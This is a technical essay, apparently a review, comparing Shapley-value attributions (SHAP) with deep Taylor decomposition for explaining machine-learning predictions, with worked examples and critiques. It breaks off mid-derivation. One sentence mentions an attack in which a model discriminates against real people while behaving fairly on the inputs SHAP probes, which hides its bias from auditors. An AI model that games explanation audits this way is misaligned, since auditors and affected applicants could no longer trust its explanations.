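# Can There Be a Unified Theory of Explanation for Machine Learning? Shapley Values, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Rate-Distortion

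## What a theory of explanation would have to do

Machine learning builds a program by fitting a function to examples. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay can gather records of past loans instead of writing rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a function until its outputs match what the borrowers did. The resulting function, called a trained model, may predict very well and still contain millions of numbers that nobody chose or can interpret. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to explain why such a model produced a particular output. They have dozens of methods, some with serious mathematics behind them, but no agreed account of what the methods should compute.

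### A model, a prediction and a comparison

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, treat the trained model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), called features, and returns a single number f(x), a score used to make a decision. A feature may be a pixel, a word or one column of a table. In one of their examples, the model predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. It predicted low strength for one sample. According to the explanation, the sample's low cement content and below-average age reduced the prediction, while a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offset them. The same model's prediction for another sample would need its own explanation.

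People want explanations for different reasons. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) mentions a loan applicant who is turned down by a bank's system and wants to check that the refusal was lawful. It also describes the winning entry in an image-recognition contest, which recognised horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. Organisers and contestants had overlooked the watermark for years, and the entry's test results did not reveal that it relied on it.

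An invented loan model shows what a theory of explanation would have to deal with. Suppose the score is three times income minus twice debt, both in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank lends at 10 or above. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 scores 12 − 6 = 6 and is refused. The simplest explanation lists the two terms, +12 from income and −6 from debt. Another explanation compares the applicant with a typical successful one, who has an income of 5 and a debt of 1 and scores 13. The applicant falls 7 points short, 3 because of income and 4 because of debt. Income was the main thing in the applicant's favour in the first explanation but is a reason for the refusal in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same.

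The reference, which many papers call the baseline, is the value or distribution of values that stands in for a feature when we treat it as absent. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, giving each feature's contribution to the prediction at x relative to a reference x′. They argue that people who blame a cause are already comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. For photographs they use a black image as the reference. Other common choices are the average of the data, a random training example or a blurred copy of the picture, and the model itself doesn't determine which one to use.

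Most methods also aim for completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Both loan explanations satisfy this, since 12 − 6 = 6 − 0 and −3 − 4 = 6 − 13. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when someone uses the score as a quantity, such as to set an insurance premium, and less when only the top label counts. But completeness is a weak requirement because it fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the inputs. In the second explanation, attributing all 7 points to debt would also satisfy it.

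The loan model's output is easy to divide among the features because each has its own term. Division is harder when features are multiplied. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. The whole output is therefore an interaction between the features, and two standard methods split it equally between them. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, the second feature gets all the credit because it is the only one that differs from the input. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid, each for its own comparison.

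Modern models are full of such interactions. A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. That last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so that a unit k computes

a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j · w_jk + b_k),

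where a_j are the outputs below, w_jk the weights and b_k the constant. A network made only of these units is linear in pieces. Near almost any input it behaves like the loan model, with a fixed weight for each feature, but the weights change abruptly from one region to the next. Samek and colleagues note that the number of these breaks can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of layers. They fed an image classifier successive video frames of a man lifting a barbell, and the local weights (the gradient) changed far faster than the prediction did. Reading off the terms, which worked for the loan, would give a different explanation with each frame.

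### The request for a theory

Samek and Müller wrote in 2019 that the field lacked a theory with "a formal and universally agreed definition of what explanations are". They saw first steps towards such a theory in work based on Taylor expansions and in work that sets out axioms, which are properties that any acceptable explanation must have.

The review by Samek and colleagues names three candidates. Shapley values divide the output among the features according to each one's average contribution. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Rate-distortion explanation looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep the output nearly unchanged. All three have a proper mathematical basis, but Samek and colleagues considered the foundational work limited because it left several questions unanswered.

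A theory of explanation would have to decide how much weight to give the model and how much to give the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure and has no connection with age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model will use the patient's age to correct the reading. Changing the age may therefore change the prediction, even though age by itself carries no information in the data about who is ill. An engineer checking which inputs the model uses would want age in the explanation, but a doctor looking for risk factors could wrongly conclude that age is one.

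Causal links between features raise a similar problem. If an applicant's occupation largely determines their salary, and the bank's model uses both, should the explanation name both or only the occupation? Samek and colleagues also noted this as an open question.

A theory of explanation would also have to define what makes one explanation better than another. Explanations can't be checked against outcomes as predictions can, because a person who could write down the right explanation would already have to understand the model. Researchers have used substitutes, each of which has a weakness, according to the review. They delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls, but this test is indirect. They check axioms, but these are usually too general to settle a particular case. Or they build artificial data with known answers, but then have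 to show that the artificial problem resembles a real one.

Even the form of an explanation is unsettled. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision. Taken literally, that is a set, but most of the methods in the tutorial produce a score for every feature. It is not obvious what it would mean for a set of three pixels to agree with a list of fifty thousand scores.

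Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, report that there is still no consensus on what an explanation is, and no standard formal definition even for explanations in terms of features. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 11% as containing a formal definition of what the explanation should achieve. The model agreed with the researchers' own reading in 88% of a small sample, so the 11% is rough, but an error of that size cannot account for the difference between the two figures. Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners also suggests a lack of consensus, since the 24 mentions of feature attribution in the answers were spread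 over 16 techniques.

### What "unified" could mean

Advocates and skeptics of a unified theory use the term for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The boldest claim is that a universal method exists, one procedure that gives the correct explanation whatever the use. The engineer, the rejected applicant and the regulator would all receive the same list of numbers. Uniqueness theorems make this claim attractive. Once we specify the model's output when only some features are known, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a short list of axioms. Sarpong and Commey point out that the theorem leaves that prior choice open. In the loan example, income came out at +12 or −3 depending on the comparison. A defender can answer that the comparison belongs to the question, and that the method is universal once someone has asked a definite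 question. The reply is fair, but it leaves much of the work to the person asking rather than to the theory.

A common formalism is a more modest aim. Here one mathematical language contains the existing methods as special cases, so that each corresponds to some setting of the same few dials. Sarpong and Commey propose a framework of this sort with five:

| Choice | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Value function | what the output is when only some features are known |
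| Reference | what the input is compared with |
| Path | the route from the reference to the input |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby |
| Conservation rule | what quantity passes back through the network, and how |

Such a language helps researchers find exactly where two methods differ, but it doesn't determine which one to use. Sarpong and Commey draw the same conclusion about their own framework, arguing that no method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they made. A formalism can also be so loose that any list of numbers fits it, in which case fitting every known method into it is no achievement.

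The sailor needs something closer to a common criterion, a test that takes a model, an input and a proposed explanation and decides whether the explanation is correct. Haufe and colleagues complain that the field mostly lacks one. They say the inventors of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of the input, never defined which features it should highlight. Whatever features LIME returns are then important by definition, so it cannot be wrong. Haufe and colleagues want formal criteria, but they expect a different one for each use. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) argues the opposite, that all explanation has a single target, reality itself, and that reaching it requires causal assumptions.

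These claims are loosely connected. The boldest, that one method is universally correct, presupposes a criterion of correctness. But a single criterion could take the user's purpose into account and favour one method for auditing a model and another for advising an applicant, so having a criterion does not imply that one method is universally correct. A formalism might also cover every existing method without resolving the dispute about correctness.

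### A test case with two features

The disagreement appears even with a very simple function. Let f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2), the larger of two numbers, and take the input (2, 1), so the output is 2. For example, a lender might hold two credit ratings for each applicant and count only the better one. There is no training data, and anyone can see everything the function does, so if people still disagree about the explanation, the reason cannot be ignorance of the model.

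The first feature plainly matters. It is less clear whether the second does. Raising or lowering x2 slightly leaves the output at 2, and so does setting it to zero. But if both features are set to zero, restoring x2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so x2 can contribute when x1 is zero.

It is also possible to build this function in more than one way. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) uses the identity max(x1, x2) = x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1). At (2, 1) the ReLU unit receives −1 and outputs zero, so x2 sends nothing forward. Montavon and colleagues, who used the same function as a test case, wrote it for non-negative inputs as

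ReLU( ½ ReLU(x1 − x2) + ½ ReLU(x2 − x1) + ½ ReLU(x1 + x2) ).

At (2, 1) the three inner units output 1, 0 and 3, and the total is ½ + 0 + 1½ = 2. Here x2 does send something forward, because it raises the third unit's output to 3 and lowers the first unit's to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function must receive the same explanation. Someone who wants to explain the computation step by step might see no reason to accept this requirement.

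The difficulty arises with the minimum of two numbers as well as the maximum. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the minimum at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, and it assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can change gives each feature one half. Both methods satisfy completeness and implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either result was "somewhat subjective", even though they were promoting integrated gradients.

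With max(x1, x2) at (2, 1), then, there is an output of 2 to account for. How much of it should go to x2?

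## The case for Shapley values as the general theory

The Shapley value gives x2 a share of 0.5 and x1 the remaining 1.5. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The rule's appeal as a general theory of attribution rests on the uniqueness theorem, which needs only four axioms.

### Dividing a total among players

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a value function v. For any subset S of the players, v(S) is what they could earn without the others. To turn a prediction into a game, we treat the features as players and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known. For max(x1, x2) at (2, 1), with zero in place of an unknown feature, this gives

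v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 1, v({1, 2}) = 2.

Now let the features arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. If x1 comes first, it adds 2 and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it adds 1 and x1 adds another 1. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders, so x1 receives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and x2 receives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. With n players there are n! orders, and collecting those in which the same set S comes before player i gives the general formula:

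φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i. The second is i's marginal contribution to S.

The four axioms are these:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅). For a model this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
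- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set receives nothing.
- Linearity: the shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each game.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that linearity means an ensemble's attributions are a combination of its member models' attributions.

The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms starts with a simple game u_T, in which a group earns 1 if it includes every member of some set T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Every game with v(∅) = 0 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity fixes the shares there too. Shapley's formula satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

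In the running example the sum is

v = 2·u_{1} + 1·u_{2} − 1·u_{1,2}.

The −1 is the interaction, meaning that the two features together yield 1 less than the sum of their separate effects. Each feature bears half of it, which gives 2 − ½ and 1 − ½. Without symmetry, the other three axioms would allow any division of the form (1 + a, 1 − a), including (1, 1) and (2, 0), where a is the fraction of the interaction charged to x2. The share x2 receives therefore depends on splitting the interaction equally.

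### From players to features

Several researchers had already used Shapley's formula on predictive models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed it as the common standard for a whole family of methods. They treated an explanation as a small model in its own right,

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z_i,

where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Any method that produces an explanation of this form belongs to their class of additive feature attribution methods, and they placed six in it.

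LIME belongs because the simple model it fits is linear. DeepLIFT compares the activity in a neural network with its activity at a reference input and passes the differences back to the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation corresponds to DeepLIFT with every reference activity set to zero. The remaining three methods already used Shapley's formula. Shapley regression values require a new model for every subset of the features, while Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence keep a single model and fill in the missing features with samples.

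Lundberg and Lee then required three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness gives zero to a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They concluded that Shapley values are the only attributions in the class with all three properties, so any other method in it must violate local accuracy or consistency. If this is right, LIME and DeepLIFT are approximations to the Shapley value rather than rivals to it, and one can ask how good those approximations are.

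Lundberg and Lee made a small error in the proof by treating symmetry as redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. For the product x1 · x2 · x3 with every feature at 1, a rule that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives essentially all the credit to x3. This rule has the three properties but differs from the Shapley value, which gives each feature a third of the credit. Restoring symmetry as a fourth condition fixes the theorem.

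Lundberg and Lee also showed that a weighted regression recovers the Shapley values, and they called the resulting method KernelSHAP (SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations). The method switches features on and off, records the model's output each time, and fits g to the results by least squares. LIME does much the same, but its inventors chose the weights by rule of thumb. In KernelSHAP a set S has the weight

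(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so g must match the model exactly at both. In the running example this forces φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 2. The two single features each have weight ½, so the regression minimises

½(2 − φ_1)² + ½(1 − φ_2)².

Substituting φ_2 = 2 − φ_1 and setting the derivative to zero gives φ_1 = 1.5 and φ_2 = 0.5, as before. For larger models, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the sets. In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model evaluations than sampling orders did to reach the same accuracy.

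Lundberg and Lee also compared the values with human judgement. In one test, fifty-two people read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, because the payment was set by the highest score. They were asked how much of the money each man was due. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, and Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers agreed with these much better than with the alternatives. This is some support for the rule, but splitting money among three men is very close to the problem Shapley designed it for, and it is harder to say what people's sense of fairness implies about the pixels of a photograph.

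### One rule, many value functions

Shapley's theorem assumes a value function v, which a trained model doesn't supply. The model needs a number for every feature, so it has no output for "income known, debt unknown". Sundararajan and Najmi objected that researchers had defined v in many different ways and obtained very different attributions, while all citing the same uniqueness theorem. They thought this made the theorem meaningless as an argument for any one method.

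Three value functions have become standard. The baseline version replaces each unknown feature with its value in a single reference input, as in the running example. The conditional version takes the model's average output over the inputs that share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The interventional version also averages, but draws the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones. If age is known to be 80 and employment is unknown, the conditional version averages over the jobs of eighty-year-olds, while the interventional version averages over everyone's jobs. The two agree when the features are independent, which they rarely are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independence to make the calculation feasible, so KernelSHAP in practice computes interventional values.

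A small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how far apart they can be. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it never reads x2. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. At the input (1, 1) the value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
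| none | ½ | ½ |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional version, learning x2 reveals x1, so x2 contributes ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Its share is ¼, the same as x1's. Under the interventional version, its share is zero.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which assigns zero to a feature that has no effect on v. Here x2 affects the conditional value function even though the model doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes that was trained on records of 442 patients and used only three of its ten features. The conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. Someone checking that a model doesn't use a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that it does.

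They found another problem with taking the conditional average directly from the training data. If each of a person's feature values is unique in the data, knowing any one of them identifies the person. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and after averaging over the orders, every feature has the same share, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar people instead of exact matches avoids this, but the attributions depend on how similar the people have to be.

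Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional version is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They argued that an explanation of an algorithm concerns what happens to its output when we set some of its inputs. Setting one input leaves the others unchanged, even if the quantities they represent would have changed together in the world.

Replacing features independently produces inputs that could never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a data set in which the third feature is the product of the other two. Replacing the third feature independently creates rows where this is no longer true. The model learned nothing about such rows, yet its outputs on them enter the explanation. The paper also points to an attack that exploits this problem,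 in which a model discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP uses, so the discrimination does not show up in the explanation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the world it describes. For a model of loan defaults, they let each applicant move the highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. For a study of leukaemia, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They found more of those 40 genes with the conditional ranking.

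The loan result was nearly certain in advance, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change that the test measures. The gene result is more informative because the researchers knew which genes mattered, while their sparse regression had picked only a few from each correlated group. The conditional values gave some credit to the rest. But Chen and colleagues could also spread the credit by training a different type of regression and keeping the interventional values, so the uneven credit was partly due to the model.

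Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a more theoretical remedy. They put axioms on the model itself instead of on v, adding two to Shapley's four. The first is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its attribution. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Under minor technical conditions, the baseline version is the only method that satisfies all six.

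This uniqueness result does cover the choice of value function, but if we replace its last condition with proportionality, the only method left is integrated gradients. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), the baseline Shapley value divides the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, which matches the features' ratio of 5 to 1. Both sets of axioms look reasonable, so the disagreement about v becomes a disagreement about which axioms to adopt, and the user still has to choose the reference.

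### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Kumar and colleagues questioned the axioms even when the features are independent, so that conditional and interventional values coincide. They mainly questioned additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. They cited a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Adding two payoffs makes sense in a game, but it is less clear why the explanation of a complicated model should have anything to do with such sums.

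Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so v is zero for every set except the full one. Each of the d features therefore receives f(x)/d, whatever its value. If two features have the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each receives ½. Raising the second feature by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising the first by the same amount increases it by only one per cent. The equal shares don't show a user which change would have the most effect.

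The two features really are equal in the sense that the Shapley value measures, because returning either one to its average wipes out the whole output. The user was asking about small changes, for which the gradient is the natural tool. Uniqueness does not depend on additivity either. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition like Lundberg and Lee's consistency. Kumar and colleagues themselves noted that dropping additivity would permit a rule that gives every active feature of a linear model the same share, even when one coefficient is a thousand times larger than another.

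Another of their objections concerns which features count as players. Suppose the lender with two credit ratings stores the second one twice, so that the model computes max(x1, x2, x3) with x3 always equal to x2. The predictions don't change, but at (2, 1, 1), with zero as the reference, the Shapley values are 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The second rating now receives two thirds in total, up from a half. Kumar and colleagues proved that the shares can shift like this under the conditional version whenever a data set contains a copied feature, and they warned that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures. Treating the two copies as a single player restores the original shares. That is easy with an exact copy, but when two features are 90% correlated, somebody has to decide whether to treat them as one player.

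They also worried about people who use attributions as advice. In one example, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, which gives x a Shapley value of +2. This person might well conclude that a higher x would raise the score, but any change from x = 1 would lower it. The Shapley value correctly accounts for the difference from the average output, but it isn't meant to show which way to change x, and users can't tell this from the value alone.

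### When an irrelevant feature comes out ahead

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a more damaging criticism, that exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. The paper considers minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction when held at their current values. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it loses the guarantee. The paper calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

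One of Huang and Marques-Silva's models has three yes-or-no features. It outputs x2 when x1 = 1 and x3 when x1 = 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Knowing that x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantees this output, and both are needed, so x3 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 1/8 when all inputs are equally likely. The opposite problem occurs at (1, 1, 1), where x1 is relevant, since x1 and x2 together guarantee the output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva then searched through the Boolean functions of three and four variables and found some in which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), focused on such reversals.

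Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the simplest case, with only two features. The model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs −½ when x2 = 0 and 3/2 when x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone fixes the output, and x2 has no effect at all as long as x1 stays where it is. The average outputs are

v(∅) = ¾, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 5/4, v({1, 2}) = 1.

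When x1 comes first it adds ¼, and when it comes second it subtracts ¼, so its Shapley value is 0. The value of x2 is ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = ¼. All of the attribution therefore goes to x2, even though x1 alone determines this prediction and x2 has no effect once x1 is fixed. Conditional and interventional values are the same here because the features are independent, so switching between them doesn't help. Létoffé and colleagues obtained the same kind of result with a continuous model, so the problem isn't caused by jumps in the function either.

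A defender can point out that the arithmetic is right, since someone who learned only that x2 = 1 would correctly raise their estimate of the output from ¾ to 5/4. The Shapley value measures such changes in the average, while relevance measures what guarantees the result, so the two need not agree. This is a fair defence of the definition, but accepting it means giving up much of the claim that the scores measure importance, which is how users read them. Hardly anyone who could see the whole model would call x1 unimportant to its output.

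The critics have since changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some sets of features should not count as coalitions. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blamed only the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) took the same view. Their replacement keeps Shapley's formula, which is a notable concession from people who had set out to refute its use. It sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature model this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. In general, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

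But the repaired scores carry less information. They always add up to 1, so they no longer divide the output among the features, and they are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. They also depend on which inputs are possible. In the running example, if credit ratings run from 0 to 2, then x1 = 2 guarantees the maximum and the scores are (1, 0). If ratings can go up to 3, only the two features together guarantee the maximum, and the scores become (½, ½).

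Létoffé and colleagues compared the repaired scores with those from the SHAP software on eleven data sets, measuring agreement between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small flower data set to zero on images of handwritten digits. They concluded that there was essentially no correlation, which is roughly accurate for the larger data sets but overstated for the smaller ones. The comparison cannot show which ranking is better, because the two methods use different definitions of importance.

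### The cost of exact values

Shapley's formula needs v for every subset of the features. Two features have four subsets, but thirty have more than a billion. An algorithm can sometimes avoid going through them all. For the maximum of n numbers, Lundberg and Lee gave one whose running time grows as the square of n.

Whether such a shortcut exists depends on both the model and the value function. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) analyzed many combinations of the two. Baseline and interventional values take polynomial time for linear regression, single decision trees and ensembles that sum the outputs of many trees, so the work grows as a power of the problem's size, not exponentially. They proved this for features that follow a hidden Markov model, a broad family of distributions in which features may depend on one another.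 The TreeSHAP algorithm had covered only the distribution of a finite data set. Conditional values are much harder to compute. With the training data as the distribution, they are NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so a fast exact method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems that have no known ones.

For ensembles that take a majority vote among their trees, computing even the baseline version is NP-hard. Marzouk and colleagues prove this by starting with a logical formula of m clauses and building one tree per clause, which votes yes if its clause is true and an extra switch feature is on. They add m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a yes majority requires every clause to be true. The input has all features at 1 and the reference has them all at 0, so each subset of the features corresponds to one way of assigning true and false. The switch then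 has a positive Shapley value exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. An ensemble that adds its trees' outputs avoids this difficulty because Shapley values are linear, so one can explain each tree separately and add up the results.

The repaired value function doesn't make the scores easier to compute. Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the exact scores, and their software estimates them by sampling feature orders. For complex models, the software also tests the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so an input outside the sample could still violate it. Huang and Marques-Silva had foreseen this kind of difficulty. For one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing any score that is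 zero for exactly the irrelevant features must therefore be at least as hard as deciding relevance.

In practice, most users rely on approximations of Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software with exact values on 3,200 predictions from small Boolean models, and the software ranked all the features correctly in only 113 of them. In about 70% of the cases, it put at most eight pairs of features in the wrong order. These errors weaken the uniqueness theorem as a reason to use Shapley values, since the theorem applies to the exact values.

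Marzouk and colleagues proved that exact Shapley values are hard to compute for several kinds of neural network, again even with a single reference input. Deep SHAP, a faster approximation that Lundberg and Lee had proposed, computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and passes them back from the output to the inputs. But Sundararajan and Najmi showed that its result depends on how the network arranges its calculation. For example, consider x1 · x2 · x3 again, with every feature at 1 and a reference of zero. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, Deep SHAP gives them a quarter each and x3 a half. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The exact Shapley value is a third for each feature in both networks.

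## The case for decomposing a prediction layer by layer

Deep SHAP's explanation changed with the order of the multiplications, which is a defect if an explanation should depend only on the function. But a trained network has already broken its task into steps, and some researchers think an explanation should follow those steps backward from the output to the input. Deep Taylor decomposition is the main attempt to turn this idea into a theory. It solves a small calculus problem at each neuron instead of running the model on many subsets of features.

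### Expanding the whole function at once

The basic tool is the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at some nearby point x̃ plus its slopes there:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i [∂f/∂x_i at x̃] · (x_i − x̃_i) + ε.

The remainder ε holds the higher-order terms, most of which involve several features at once. If f(x̃) = 0, then x̃ is a root point, and the terms in the sum account for the whole output apart from ε. Taylor decomposition makes each term the relevance of its feature:

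R_i = [∂f/∂x_i at x̃] · (x_i − x̃_i).

A feature gets relevance only if it differs from its value at the root point and the function responds to it there. The idea generalises a method from economics that Ronald Oaxaca used in 1973 to study the wage gap between men and women.

The root point x̃ serves as the reference. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe a classifier that detects buildings. For a photograph x of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so that x − x̃ contains only the building. Formally, they look for the input closest to x at which the classifier's output is zero.

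For non-negative inputs, max(x1, x2) is zero only at (0, 0), where the function has a kink and no well-defined slope. We can avoid this problem by approaching the origin along the straight line from (2, 1). Along the way, the slope is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the relevances are (2, 0), which add up to the full output of 2. The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues shows that this works for any ReLU network without added constants, and that each relevance is then the local slope times the feature's value. But a small change in the input can shift all the relevance from one feature to the other. The first feature gets all of it at (2, 1.99) and the second gets all of it at (2, 2.01), although the output barely changes.

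A suitable root point is harder to find in a large network. Samek and colleagues point out that some neurons respond to only a few inputs and others to nearly all of them. The output therefore mixes local and global effects, and there may be no root point from which a single set of slopes accounts for it. The search for the nearest root point is also slow and can get stuck. Even when it succeeds, it may find an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but makes the output collapse. A standard image classifier takes 50,176 pixels as input, and tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large effect. The difference x − x̃ then looks like noise rather than a building.

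Montavon and colleagues tried the nearest-root method on a small network for detecting a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The method put most of the relevance it assigned on the correct digit, but it left a large part of the output unassigned, in the remainder.

### One neuron at a time

Much the same group had already proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which avoids the search. Each neuron passes all the relevance it receives to the neurons that feed it, just as the current entering a junction in an electrical circuit must leave it. Completeness follows from this. But many rules for dividing the relevance have this property, and Montavon and colleagues conceded that the choice among them had been mainly heuristic. They developed deep Taylor decomposition to justify the rules.

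Let a_j be the activations in one layer, a_k those in the layer above, and R_k the relevance of neuron k. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the output.
2. For each neuron k with known relevance, write a local relevance model, R_k = c_k · a_k = c_k · max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k), and treat c_k as a positive constant. The true dependence of R_k on the layer below is far more complicated, because it runs up to the output and back.
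3. Choose a root point ã for this model, meaning a set of activations in the layer below at which the model just reaches zero.
4. Expand the model around the root point. Its first-order terms, c_k w_jk (a_j − ã_j), are messages from neuron k to the neurons below. There are no higher-order terms, because the model is linear wherever it is positive.
5. Add up the messages that each neuron j receives. The total is its relevance, R_j.
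6. Repeat from step 2 until the relevance reaches the input features.

Step 3 leaves a choice. In the hidden layers no activation can be negative, so Montavon and colleagues looked for root points with the same property. They also assumed that the constants b_k are zero or negative. Start from the actual activations and lower every one that has a positive weight by the same fraction t, leaving the rest alone. If w⁺ stands for a weight's positive part, max(0, w), the neuron's total input falls from z_k to

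z_k − t · Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik.

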